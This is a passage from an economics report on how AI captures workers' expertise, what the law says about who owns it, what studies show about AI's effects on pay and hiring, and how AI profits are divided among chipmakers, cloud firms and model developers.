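Until the fourth step, the worker's correction is a separate item in a file, although it becomes harder to isolate if someone has merged it into a summary with client details. Training then spreads its influence across the numbers that make up the adapter, where it mixes with the influence of everyone else's records. The company could train again without the worker's records, but this is expensive and requires having kept a clean copy of the rest. Methods for making a model "unlearn" something can damage its other abilities, and it is hard to check that they have worked. A rule that the company must delete logs after ninety days therefore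 achieves little if the company has already trained a model on them.

One worker who leaves cannot remove their contribution from an adapter, but a group that owns all of the records could demand that the company delete the whole adapter. Joint ownership is therefore easier to enforce than individual ownership, at least until the company builds a successor.

Employers can also capture expertise without training a model. People who use an assistant every day build up prompts, examples and saved preferences that make it work well for them, usually in an account that the employer controls. When they leave, they lose these materials, but the employer can keep using them. Ekelhart and colleagues suggest that systems should record who contributed what at the time, and should store general lessons separately from the details of a client's case so that departing workers can take the lessons with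 them. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether software can reliably separate the two.

### Meta records its own staff

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would record how its US employees used their work computers, to train *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Its software, the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a set list of apps and websites, along with occasional screenshots. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers, such as how they click buttons and use dropdown menus.

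Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data for anything else, including performance reviews. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that employees still asked how Meta would avoid collecting their health and financial information, since the software could record them using Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, advised them not to check personal email on a work computer and said they could not opt out on a work laptop. In a memo, he described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. That same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

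By early June more than 1,500 workers had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Meta paused the whole programme on 22 June because the data it had collected was open to people throughout the company. Meta said it had no sign that employees had viewed the data improperly. In mid-September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) still described the programme as suspended.

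The protest won concessions that no employee could have got alone, but the recording stopped only because of a security failure. The episode supports the idea that workers do better by refusing together, but it doesn't show that refusing would have been enough to stop the recording.

It is also unclear how much expertise Meta was capturing. Almost everyone can use a dropdown menu, so that skill earns no premium for an AI to take away. Records of how an experienced engineer tracks down a fault would be much more valuable, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have wanted those too. *Meta暂停监控训练员工键盘鼠标行为* (凤凰网科技, 2026) relays a Guardian report that cites notes of an internal meeting. According to the notes, Zuckerberg told staff that AI models learn by watching very smart people do things, and that the skills of Meta's engineers would greatly improve the models' coding.

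### Experts who sell their know-how

An AI developer that cannot record employees can pay people to demonstrate their work. Roytburg describes reports that OpenAI, through Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from earlier jobs, after removing anything confidential. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than a hundred former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Ajunwa's *AI and Captured Capital* cites a report that Kenyan workers received as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling disturbing text to help make ChatGPT safer. The bankers have scarcer know-how and far better job alternatives, which probably explains most of the difference in pay.

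These trainers at least know what they are selling. But even a generous hourly rate may not reflect what the know-how is worth, because the builder pays once and can use it indefinitely. The rate also doesn't compensate the people who still do the job. In the example of the two workers, suppose a builder needs only one set of records. Each worker loses 3 once the AI exists, whoever supplied the data. Refusing won't prevent that loss if the other worker is going to sell, so each is better off selling for almost any fee. Someone who has already left the occupation, like the former bankers, loses nothing and can charge even less. The price therefore tends towards what the person with least to lose will accept.

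Many experts train AI as a side effect of checking its work. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu call the result the *codifier's curse* in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). People who can judge AI output are in demand while it needs checking, but the next system learns from their corrections and needs less checking, so experts who do the job well help to make it unnecessary.

The curse should be weaker in work that keeps changing. A support agent's corrections from last year are little help with a product that came out last week, so the company needs new ones. Cullen and colleagues expect even very capable AI systems to need examples from people who know a particular firm and its clients. Experts in a changing field can therefore keep selling their judgement, which they may be able to sell only once in a stable field.

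### The employer's claim

Employers have a good case for owning what their systems learn. They paid for the hours in which workers made the records, and often for the training that made them good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that support centres lose 60% of their agents each year, at a cost of $10,000 to $20,000 per agent, and that the average supervisor spends at least 20 hours a week coaching weaker agents. The software company they studied also supplied the product, the customers and the technical documents, and it recorded which chats had gone well. An agent's chat logs would be worth very little without all this.

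*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) offers some support for the employers' side. It traces productivity gains at firms that invest in AI to durable, firm-specific knowledge that builds up as people learn by doing. If most of what an AI system learns is how one company works, the worker could not have sold that knowledge elsewhere. But employees do the learning, so the finding also fits the workers' side.

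Workers reply that they sold their time, and that their wages did not account for a system that keeps using their skills after they leave. If everyone understood when they took a job that their work could train such a system, employers that train AI on their staff would have to offer higher wages to attract them, which might resolve the dispute. But few people seem to understand this. In the 2025 survey, only 9.4% of workers correctly answered all three opening questions about the role of human examples in AI. Most workers also have little choice. In an OECD survey cited by Cullen and colleagues, 90% of the US firms that collect data on their workers said that workers could not opt out.

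Joint production doesn't determine how the assistant's value is split. The assistant may depend on the agents' chats as much as on the company's contribution, but any one agent's chats add almost nothing, because it would work almost as well with those of the thousands of other agents. The employer's strongest advantage is that it already holds everyone's records and deals with each worker separately.

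### What the law now says

US law mostly leaves the question to the employment contract, which the employer usually writes. Under the "work made for hire" rule, the employer owns the copyright in anything an employee produces within the scope of the job, and Britain has a similar rule. An employee whose reports train an AI system therefore has no copyright claim, whatever courts decide about training on other people's work. Contractors in the United States often keep the copyright unless they sign it away, but a company that hires them to train AI will normally have them do so.

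Copyright was designed for finished works, and it doesn't protect methods or skills. Cullen and colleagues point out that keystroke logs and screen recordings fit poorly into the old legal categories, because until recently hardly anyone collected them or saw value in them. Trade secret law protects a company's confidential information. Courts have long let employees take their general skill and knowledge to the next job, but that rule doesn't stop the employer from keeping a copy of what they know.

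Data protection law gives workers somewhat more. Most US state privacy laws exclude employment data, although California's has covered employees since 2023. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a lawful reason for collecting personal data, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to a request from their boss. Platformer reports that European privacy and labour protections kept Meta from running its recording programme there.

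The GDPR is less useful once a company has lawfully collected the data. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that the regulation's right to take data elsewhere covers what a person has provided but not what a system has inferred from it, and that the right to erasure has exceptions for records an employer must keep. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, a category that excludes most workplace assistants. Those records concern how the system operates and need not show which workers contributed to it.

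Proposals for reform differ in whom they would pay. Acemoglu and colleagues, writing for The Hamilton Project, want laws that discourage "expertise theft" by supporting workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output. Ajunwa would let workers license their data, and would make firms that use it for automation pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. With the fund, nobody would need to trace what the system learned from each worker's corrections. Under licensing, a firm could turn to another worker with the same know-how, unless workers acted together, as some unions have begun to do in contracts that restrict AI training.

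A union at one company can refuse to hand over its members' know-how, but it cannot control what people sell elsewhere. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) therefore proposes organisations that would bargain with AI builders on behalf of whole groups of people who produce information. This proposal faces a legal obstacle in the United States because many people paid to train AI are independent contractors, and competition law can treat contractors who agree on a price as a cartel.

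## Has AI at work changed pay and hiring so far?

Researchers cannot observe the same job with and without AI at the same time, so most compare changes between places that use AI heavily and places that hardly use it. If pay rises by 5% in the first group and 8% in the second, the *difference-in-differences* is −3 percentage points. That is the effect of AI only if pay would otherwise have risen by the same percentage in both groups.

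The answer also depends on how researchers decide who is affected. Some ask workers whether they use AI. Others score each occupation's *exposure*, meaning how much of its work AI could do or people already use AI to do. The investment firm Apollo compared five exposure measures and found that the measures differed most on the jobs people most often call at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

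### Danish workers with and without chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 Danish occupations that chatbots can help with, including software developers, accountants, customer support specialists and teachers. The national statistics office sent the invitations, so the researchers could link each person's answers to official monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupation. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation whose employers had not encouraged chatbots, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

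Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than these non-users, and other users about 4% more. But both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT had not widened the gaps by December 2024. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%. Daily users saw no effect on their earnings either, nor did people who said they saved over an hour a day. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

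Work tasks changed more than pay or hiring. Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and trained their staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users had taken on new kinds of task where employers had taken some initiative on chatbots, compared with about 8% where employers had done nothing. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking the AI's output or making sure people used it properly. Some teachers who had never used chatbots had extra work because their students used them.

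The reason pay stayed the same is unclear. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may overestimate the time they save, or may accept the same pay because the job has become more pleasant. Rigid pay scales cannot be the whole explanation, since software developers and marketers, whose pay is more flexible, did no better than teachers. Another possible reason is that being good with a chatbot doesn't make a worker much harder to replace if anyone can use the same one.

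Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few users switched to affect the average noticeably. Chatbots may explain little of this difference, because people often change occupation for better pay and the comparison group included people who had not switched.

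The researchers also looked at hiring. Young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from a starting level of about 8%. It fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the estimates rule out an extra fall there of more than a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, their adoption could account for at most this much of the decline:

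0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

Comparing AI users with non-users misses any effect that both groups share. For example, employers may stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet. Humlum and Vestergaard find little sign of a wider shock, since the 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings held steady at 20%. But their data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much of a job by themselves.

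### Pay in eleven American occupations

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared occupations instead of users and found that pay had fallen behind in those most exposed to AI. They used official figures for 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025 and scored each occupation by the share of its tasks for which people had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Eleven occupations, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and data-entry keyers, scored at least 0.5 and counted as highly exposed. From 2023 onwards, real pay in these 11 was 6.7% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This figure is a difference in the level of pay between 2015–2022 and 2023–2025, not an annual rate.

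The estimate depends heavily on where the researchers draw the line.

| Score that counts as highly exposed | Number of occupations | Estimated effect on real pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | About 35 | −1.9% |
| 0.5 or more | 11 | −6.7% |
| 0.6 or more | 7 | −1.7% (not statistically significant) |

The strictest cut-off gives the smallest loss, though it should give the largest if stricter definitions pick out harder-hit jobs, as Edlich and Slok argue.

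Their figures for individual occupations give another reason for doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by 6.1% for programmers but rose by 2.6% for customer service representatives, who make up almost half of the workers in the 11 occupations. The simple average for the 11 fell by 0.9%, while the average for all 321 occupations rose by 0.4%. Because that gap is only 1.3 percentage points, much of the 6.7% probably comes from 2025 or from changes before ChatGPT.

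The pandemic makes the earlier years a poor baseline. Technology firms hired heavily during it and then cut back, which could have slowed pay growth in several of these occupations even without AI. Pay in the comparison group may have been unusual too. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points out that building data centres has increased demand for electricians and builders, whose work has little exposure to AI. The AI boom could therefore have widened the gap by raising their pay, without reducing anyone else's.

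The finding of no detectable job losses is also weak, because the estimates are compatible with anything from a 21% fall in employment to an 11% rise. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* cites official US figures in which jobs in 18 AI-exposed occupations fell by 0.2% while total employment grew by 0.8%.

Edlich and Slok report larger pay losses for some groups, including 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% for service workers. They caution that the service figure comes from a small sample. At most one of the 11 highly exposed occupations, medical transcription, is service work, so the figure is weak evidence about the waiters and childcare workers they mention.

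Slok and his Apollo colleague conclude that firms are capturing AI's productivity gains by holding down pay, but they measured neither productivity nor profits. According to The Next Web, Slok concedes that profit margins have not yet risen outside the largest technology companies. Apollo's business depends partly on how investors judge AI, which is a reason to check the results, and the detailed figures they published make that fairly easy. Based on those figures, a small loss of pay is plausible, but 6.7% is probably too high.

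### Fewer first jobs

The best evidence that AI is affecting jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers, and the data in its latest version run to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks.

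From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. The shortfall compares the first group's actual employment with what it would have been if it had grown as fast as the second:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

A year earlier, the same measure was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

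Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI have become less likely to leave, as have workers in general. Diane Gherson, a former head of human resources at IBM, says in the article in The Next Web that companies are quietly hiring less for low-paid jobs with high turnover. A support centre that loses 60% of its agents a year can go from ten agents to six without layoffs by replacing only two of the six who leave. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

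Measured pay has changed much less. In the payroll data, young people's starting salaries have no clear relationship with how exposed their jobs are to AI. Among people of all ages who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. The data leave out bonuses, overtime, commission and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs, so some losses may be missing.

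Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly work with it. Handing over tasks one standard deviation more was associated with about 10% lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. Working with Claude more was not associated with such a decline, and growth among workers over 40 was slightly faster where it was more common. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or a general hiring slump would not obviously produce that pattern.

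Critics have several other explanations, including education, since the most exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers adjust for this, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halves, from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure understates AI's effect if AI replaces what people learn at college, but the adjustment is right and the original figure is too high if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared.

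Another explanation is that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then returned to normal. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, to a peak in 2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had undone the boom by late 2022, and the further drop of about 17 points since then is harder to explain this way. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, find that remote work explains much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a link in their payroll data after allowing for remote work.

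The most serious concern is that ADP's clients may not represent the country. They are larger than the average firm, and the study includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government household survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where recent changes to the survey's weights explain part of the difference. The decline therefore looks real in white-collar industries, but 19% is probably too high for the whole economy.

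The Danish results also cast doubt on the claim that AI caused the decline, since firms that had adopted chatbots did not cut young workers' share of jobs any faster than other firms. In the United States, the decline was steepest in the states where people use Claude the most, but those states may differ in other ways. Both results could be right if employers everywhere are holding back on hiring because of what they expect AI to do.

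More recent figures show that the slowdown has not affected all young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports, in the October 2026 update of a monthly tracker based on the same payroll data, that employment of home health aides, whose work has little exposure to AI, has grown fastest among those aged 22 to 25. The slowdown also extends beyond the United States. Goldman Sachs found that job growth since late 2022 has been weaker in industries more exposed to AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to a Korean news report by 이 (2026), *"신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도*.

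### The price of schooling and experience

AI may change what employers pay for even if average pay stays the same. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) looked for this change in a US government survey of earnings from 2018 to June 2026. It compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed.

Before ChatGPT, workers in the exposed occupations earned about 7.5% more for each extra year of schooling. That premium has since fallen by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the change in the less exposed occupations. Over a four-year degree, the loss adds up to about 2.2% of pay.

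An extra year of experience now raises pay by more than it used to early in a career, and by less late in one. For someone with three years of experience, another year adds about 0.26 points more than before. At 15 years there is no clear change, and at 25 years another year adds 0.12 points less. Adding up the yearly changes implies that a worker with 25 years of experience is still about 2.4% further ahead of a complete beginner than before, compared with about 2.8% for someone with 18 years.

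Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI supplies knowledge that people can write down and teach. The model has the form:

output = F(the worker's codified knowledge + the AI's codified knowledge, judgement from practice)

As AI's contribution grows, workers' own book learning becomes less scarce and earns less. Judgement becomes more valuable if it complements book learning, and people gain judgement fastest early in their careers. Long experience may also include habits tied to older ways of working, which lose value.

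The results fit the model, and the researchers found no similar change when they tested for one at the start of the pandemic. But they did not observe judgement or AI use. They used years of schooling as a proxy for codified knowledge and years since leaving school as a proxy for practice. Changes in hiring could also produce some of the same pattern. If employers hire fewer beginners and choose them more carefully, workers with a few years' experience will be a stronger group than before. A higher return to early experience also does not help people who cannot get a first job.

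He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, make a bolder claim about skill from weaker evidence. They compared Beijing neighbourhoods using five million job adverts from 2018 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, neighbourhoods one standard deviation more exposed to AI had about 14% lower advertised pay. They attribute the fall partly to educated workers crowding into the same districts and partly to deskilling, because the pay gain associated with exposure shrinks as education rises.

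However, pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had already peaked in 2021, when the government was tightening its control of technology companies. The result holds after adjusting for this and for the property slump. But a second method failed a test of whether pay in different neighbourhoods had followed similar trends before ChatGPT. The estimated loss had also shrunk by 2024 and was no longer statistically significant.

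### Freelancers and call centres

Freelancers sell each job separately, so falling demand can reduce their income faster than an employee's. Rajpal cites research in which freelancers in exposed occupations lost contracts and earnings after generative AI arrived. Those with the best ratings fared no better than the rest, and perhaps worse. Among US employees, by contrast, the return to early experience has risen. Clients may pay for a good reputation mainly to avoid bad work, and may see less need for it when AI can produce a decent draft. UCLA Anderson Review describes a shift from experience to price, which fits this explanation.

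*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, describes more directly how freelancers can lose the gain from faster work. Most of the freelancers used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they generally thought it would replace other people. The study concludes that when clients use the same tools, the price comes to be based on the shorter time the work takes.

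Suppose a freelancer charges 100 for a job that takes five hours, and AI cuts the time to two. A client who knows this and keeps to the old hourly rate of 20 will offer 40. The freelancer then needs two and a half times as many jobs to earn the same, and the client captures the entire gain. Thirty interviews can show that this happens, but they can't establish how often.

Some freelancers have found more work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares contracts for AI-related work with other contracts in the same category. In the first 90 days, clients bought about 41% more hours on hourly AI-related contracts, while posted hourly rates differed much less. Freelancers with these contracts may therefore earn more, but mainly by working longer. The 41% figure covers only freelancers who were hired and recorded hours, so it excludes anyone who could not find work.

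Call centres show how jobs can shrink in one place and grow in another. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that worldwide call-centre employment in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

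Yet the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, is still adding jobs. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts this growth with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that contact centres and other outsourcing firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association.

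These figures can all be correct. The Philippine total includes other kinds of outsourced work, and companies can move jobs to cheaper countries while the worldwide number falls. AI may even encourage the move, because a tool that helps the weakest agents most, as the assistant trained on support chats did, makes it less risky to hire cheaper, less experienced staff abroad. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the Apollo economist Slok as saying that AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion. If he is right, an American agent can lose a job to another person partly because of AI.

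### Why the results differ

The main studies compare different people over different periods.

| Study | Comparison | Data end | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users in the same occupations | December 2024 | No effect above 2% | No extra change at workplaces that encourage chatbots |
| Edlich and Slok | 11 highly exposed US occupations and 310 others | 2025 | 6.7% lower, but under 2% with other cut-offs | Too imprecise to tell |
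| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | Little difference in base pay | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25 |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | US workers in the most and least exposed quarters of occupations | June 2026 | Schooling earns less, early experience earns more | Not studied |

Average pay can stay flat while some people lose a great deal. Suppose an office has three juniors on 3,000 a month and seven seniors on 5,000, so average pay is 4,400. One junior leaves and the office doesn't hire a replacement. The young person who would have got the job doesn't appear in the pay figures, and the average rises to about 4,560 although nobody has had a raise. The office could then cut everyone's pay by 3% and the average would still be slightly higher than at the start.

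The group that loses may also be too small to affect the total. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the US payroll sample. Some workers' gains can offset others' losses in the total, since AI may take over one worker's easiest tasks and another's most expert ones. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so they may respond to weaker demand by hiring less and letting inflation erode wages.

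The type of comparison seems to matter more than Denmark's job protections in explaining why Danish workers saw no effect. The Danish study would miss a loss that hit everyone in an occupation, while in the American studies the end of a pandemic boom can look like an effect of AI. Job protections probably aren't the explanation, because hiring and firing cost little in Denmark, as in the United States, and most workers in the survey negotiate their pay every year. The Danish data also end earlier, which may matter but cannot explain the whole difference, because the gap among young Americans in the payroll data was already large in 2024.

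Freelancers differ from both groups because nobody pays them between jobs. An employee who finishes an hour early usually gets another task and the same salary, but a freelancer who charges by the hour loses an hour's income unless there is more work to fill it.

None of these studies directly measures deskilling. The Danish survey comes closest because it records new tasks, but it doesn't establish whether the job as a whole now requires more or less skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but they didn't measure how the remaining jobs have changed. The studies of schooling and of Beijing infer changes in the value of skill from pay, but a support job may pay less either because it has become easier or because fewer companies need people to do it. Rajpal relies on what freelancers say about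 their own work. Althoff and Reichardt's finding that job adverts now use less specialised language is more direct evidence about what employers ask for.

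## Which companies and people earn the money from AI?

The deployer in the ten-agent example saves 16,000 a month in wages, and the licence fee determines how much of that goes to the builder. The assumed fee is 4,000, and running the system costs the builder 1,500. Actual fees depend mostly on how many other builders sell something similar.

### What sets the licence fee?

A builder with no competitors could charge this deployer almost 16,000. But a builder usually has many customers and can't tell what the system is worth to each of them. Suppose four deployers would save 16,000, 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 a month. If the builder has to set one price for all four, it earns the most by charging just under 12,000. Two deployers buy, and the builder makes about 21,000 after running costs. The deployer with the largest saving keeps about 4,000. The two with the smallest savings don't buy, although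 serving them would cost less than they would save.

Charging by use partly solves the builder's problem, because customers who use a system heavily often save the most. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rather than from subscriptions.

He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, model what happens when a second builder enters the market. If the two systems are equally good, the builders undercut each other until the fee equals the cost of providing the service. That would be 1,500 in the example, leaving the deployer with 14,500. If one system is better, its builder can charge more:

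highest fee = rival's cost + (saving with the better system − saving with the rival's)

Suppose the deployer would need seven agents with the rival's system instead of six, so the rival's system saves 12,000. The builder of the better system can then charge up to 1,500 + 4,000 = 5,500, and the deployer keeps 10,500. The better system replaces four agents, but its builder earns a premium only for the fourth, because the rival's system could have replaced the other three.

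In the model, the better builder also wins every customer that either system could help, even if its lead is small. That hasn't happened so far, since several builders each sell billions of dollars of AI services a quarter. The model assumes that computing power is abundant and that a builder can serve any number of customers, but in 2026 builders are competing for scarce computing power. Customers also differ in which system suits them best. The model's prediction about prices therefore looks more reliable than its prediction about market shares.

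### Inventors and the assets they need

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the business scholar David Teece asked why inventors often earn less than their imitators or suppliers. An invention usually needs *complementary assets*, such as factories, a sales network or a repair service, to make money. Teece argued that if competitors can copy the invention but the complementary asset is scarce, most of the profit goes to the asset's owner.

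One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI invented and began selling in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and maintenance for such a complicated machine. General Electric already sold them medical equipment and could provide both, while EMI had to build a service network from nothing. EMI lost its lead within about six years and soon left the business.

An inventor earns more from an invention if it is hard to copy, or if many suppliers compete to provide everything else the invention needs. AI models are fairly easy to copy, because researchers publish many of their methods and take the rest with them when they change employer. The chips that run the models are much harder to copy.

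### Chips, data centres and models

An organization that deploys AI pays an application firm or a model developer. That company rents computing power from a cloud company, which buys chips, mostly from Nvidia. Profits vary enormously among these companies. The table shows their results for the third quarter of 2026 (August to October for Nvidia).

| Company | What it does | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
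|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs chips | $115.8bn | $77.5bn profit | 67 cents profit |
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing power | $3.7bn | $0.2bn profit | 6 cents profit |
| Anthropic | Develops models | $17.0bn | $0.6bn loss | 3 cents loss |
| OpenAI | Develops models | $10.0bn | $10.9bn loss | 109 cents loss |

OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure, which normally leaves out some costs, such as pay in shares.

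Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and data centres accounted for 93% of its sales, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Most model developers need its chips, so Nvidia earns money whichever of them succeeds. Customers also depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming the chips, and switching to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retesting years of work. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, estimates in *一万亿美元砸向AI，真正赚到钱的只有这三类公司* (2026) that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

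Some of Nvidia's suppliers are also hard to replace. Huxiu's *AI的钱，被谁赚走了？* (2026) puts the *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after production costs, at 66% for TSMC, which manufactures the chips, and at 75–85% for the makers of high-speed memory. It predicts that the memory makers' margins will fall once new factories end the current shortage. Data centres need server assemblers just as much, but many firms can do that work. Two large Chinese server makers have a net margin of only about 3.8%, according to the same article.

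The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reaches a different ranking in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (2026). He estimates that application firms earn 40% of the gross profit from AI, companies that rent out chips 28%, companies that run models 24%, data-centre landlords 5% and power companies 3%. The ranking depends on his assumption that application firms have a 40% margin. Chipmakers don't appear because he measures profit before cloud companies deduct the fall in their chips' value.

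CoreWeave made a net loss of $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion. Depreciation and amortisation, probably mostly on chips, came to $1.89 billion, and interest came to another $846 million. Much of what CoreWeave's customers pay therefore goes to Nvidia and to lenders. CoreWeave could keep more in future if its prices rise. Its chief executive told investors that prices in new long-term contracts were moving to $20–25 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity, compared with the roughly $9 million that Tunguz estimates it earns now.

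The cost of computing power is already reducing model developers' profits. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in three months, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The main cause was computing power bought on short-term contracts, which cost $5 billion according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding these charges and share-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

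OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the same quarter, but its losses grew too. The revenue growth came partly from what Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, describes as aggressive price cuts. The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, since Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some. In 2025, OpenAI lost $21 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Selling AI models may still be profitable despite such losses, because developers also spend heavily on training future models. But a developer that stopped training new ones would probably lose its customers.

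Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the quarter, less than 25% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia can take in so much more because cloud companies buy chips years before the chips have paid for themselves. In spring 2026, the five largest were on track to spend more than $650 billion that year on data centres and other long-lived assets (The Next Web, *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, 2026). These companies also use chips for their own products, such as search and advertising. Even so, most of Nvidia's profit so far seems to depend on what its customers expect to earn from AI, rather than on wages that companies using AI have already saved. If those expectations prove too high, Nvidia keeps its profit, and the chip buyers, their lenders and their shareholders bear the loss.

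### Deployers and their customers

Most organisations that use AI have yet to see much profit from it. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. Only 37% said AI had made any positive contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, although more organisations were using AI widely. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. But 80% of those who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive.

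These answers are people's impressions rather than audited accounts, and they don't show what happened to the time saved. Employees may have spent it on other tasks, as most chatbot users in Denmark did. About a fifth of the respondents also said that cost had limited how much AI their organisation used.

Companies may also have passed the savings on to customers because of competition. If the deployer in the ten-agent example had to give up its whole 12,000 gain through lower prices, its managers could report lower costs and no effect on profit. About 40% of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management reported lower costs there, although most of them put the reduction at 10% or less.

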